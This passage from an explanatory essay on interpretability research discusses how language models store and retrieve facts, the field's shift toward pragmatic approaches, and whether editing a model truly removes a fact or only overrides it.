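Newer tools can at least search the vectors without a list of facts to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an internal vector in words, and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. The descriptions become more informative during training, although nothing in the training directly rewards them for being accurate. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description covers everything in the vector. If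 a description only mentions Michael Jordan, for example, the second copy might fill in basketball from its own knowledge.

Google DeepMind also suggests asking why a model gives an answer instead of how it computes it. Influence functions estimate how the answer would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. They could identify the passages from which Pythia learned about Jordan, with no need to explain any of its neurons.

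Chan hopes, much as the team does, that no interesting or dangerous reasoning depends mainly on uninterpretable memorisation. In that case, it might be enough to recognise the circuits that use facts, even if nobody can explain how the model retrieves the facts or list them all.

Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and recommended other approaches, such as transcoders. He still considers the lesson useful and says it moved him away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely, though it was only one of several influences. On its own, it would be a weak reason to give up on that goal, because the team deliberately chose a task in which they didn't expect intermediate steps to be important. We can therefore learn little from their failure about computations that do have structure.

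By 2025, the whole team had changed direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, though they don't call it useless or want everyone to stop. Anthropic's team has since made a similar change, shifting from fully decomposing models towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

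### Finding, adding and removing facts

Others think the mechanism is still worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, and that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on in a model. One critic of the pragmatic approach replied that nobody can predict the uses of a major discovery, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying.

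One of the researchers behind the 2026 challenge wants to be able to add facts to a model's weights and remove them cleanly, but cares most about finding them. Memorised sequences may make up much of the information in a language model's weights. If researchers knew what stored facts typically look like, they could separate them from the general circuits, which would then be easier to study.

The argument about microfeatures doesn't rule out finding the memorised part of a network. To do that, we need to recognise the form in which it stores facts, but the intermediate states needn't mean anything. Similarly, a programmer can spot a hash table in a computer's memory without knowing what its entries are about.

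Treating the early MLPs as a black box seems least adequate when we want to remove facts. Suppose they give "basketball" a score of 5 for Michael Jordan, and an edit adds 8 to "golf". The model now answers "golf", but the original fact is still there, and undoing the edit or weakening it enough would make the model answer "basketball" again. We couldn't tell from the answers alone whether the edit had deleted the fact or only outscored it.

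This problem came up when a reader suggested that Google DeepMind change one athlete's sport, retrain the five MLPs on all the athletes with a penalty for changing the weights, and see which ones moved. Repeating this for many athletes would show how widely the model spreads each fact, and might help distinguish hashing from single-step detokenization or bagging. Someone replied that the weights that change needn't be the ones that stored the original fact, because training could override that fact with a stronger one in another layer.

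Researchers could run the proposed experiment on one of the hand-written memorising networks, where the location of each fact is known, and check whether the weights that change are the ones that store the fact. If so, the experiment would be worth trying on Pythia, though a trained network may respond differently to the same edit. Otherwise, it would be of little use for finding facts in Pythia.
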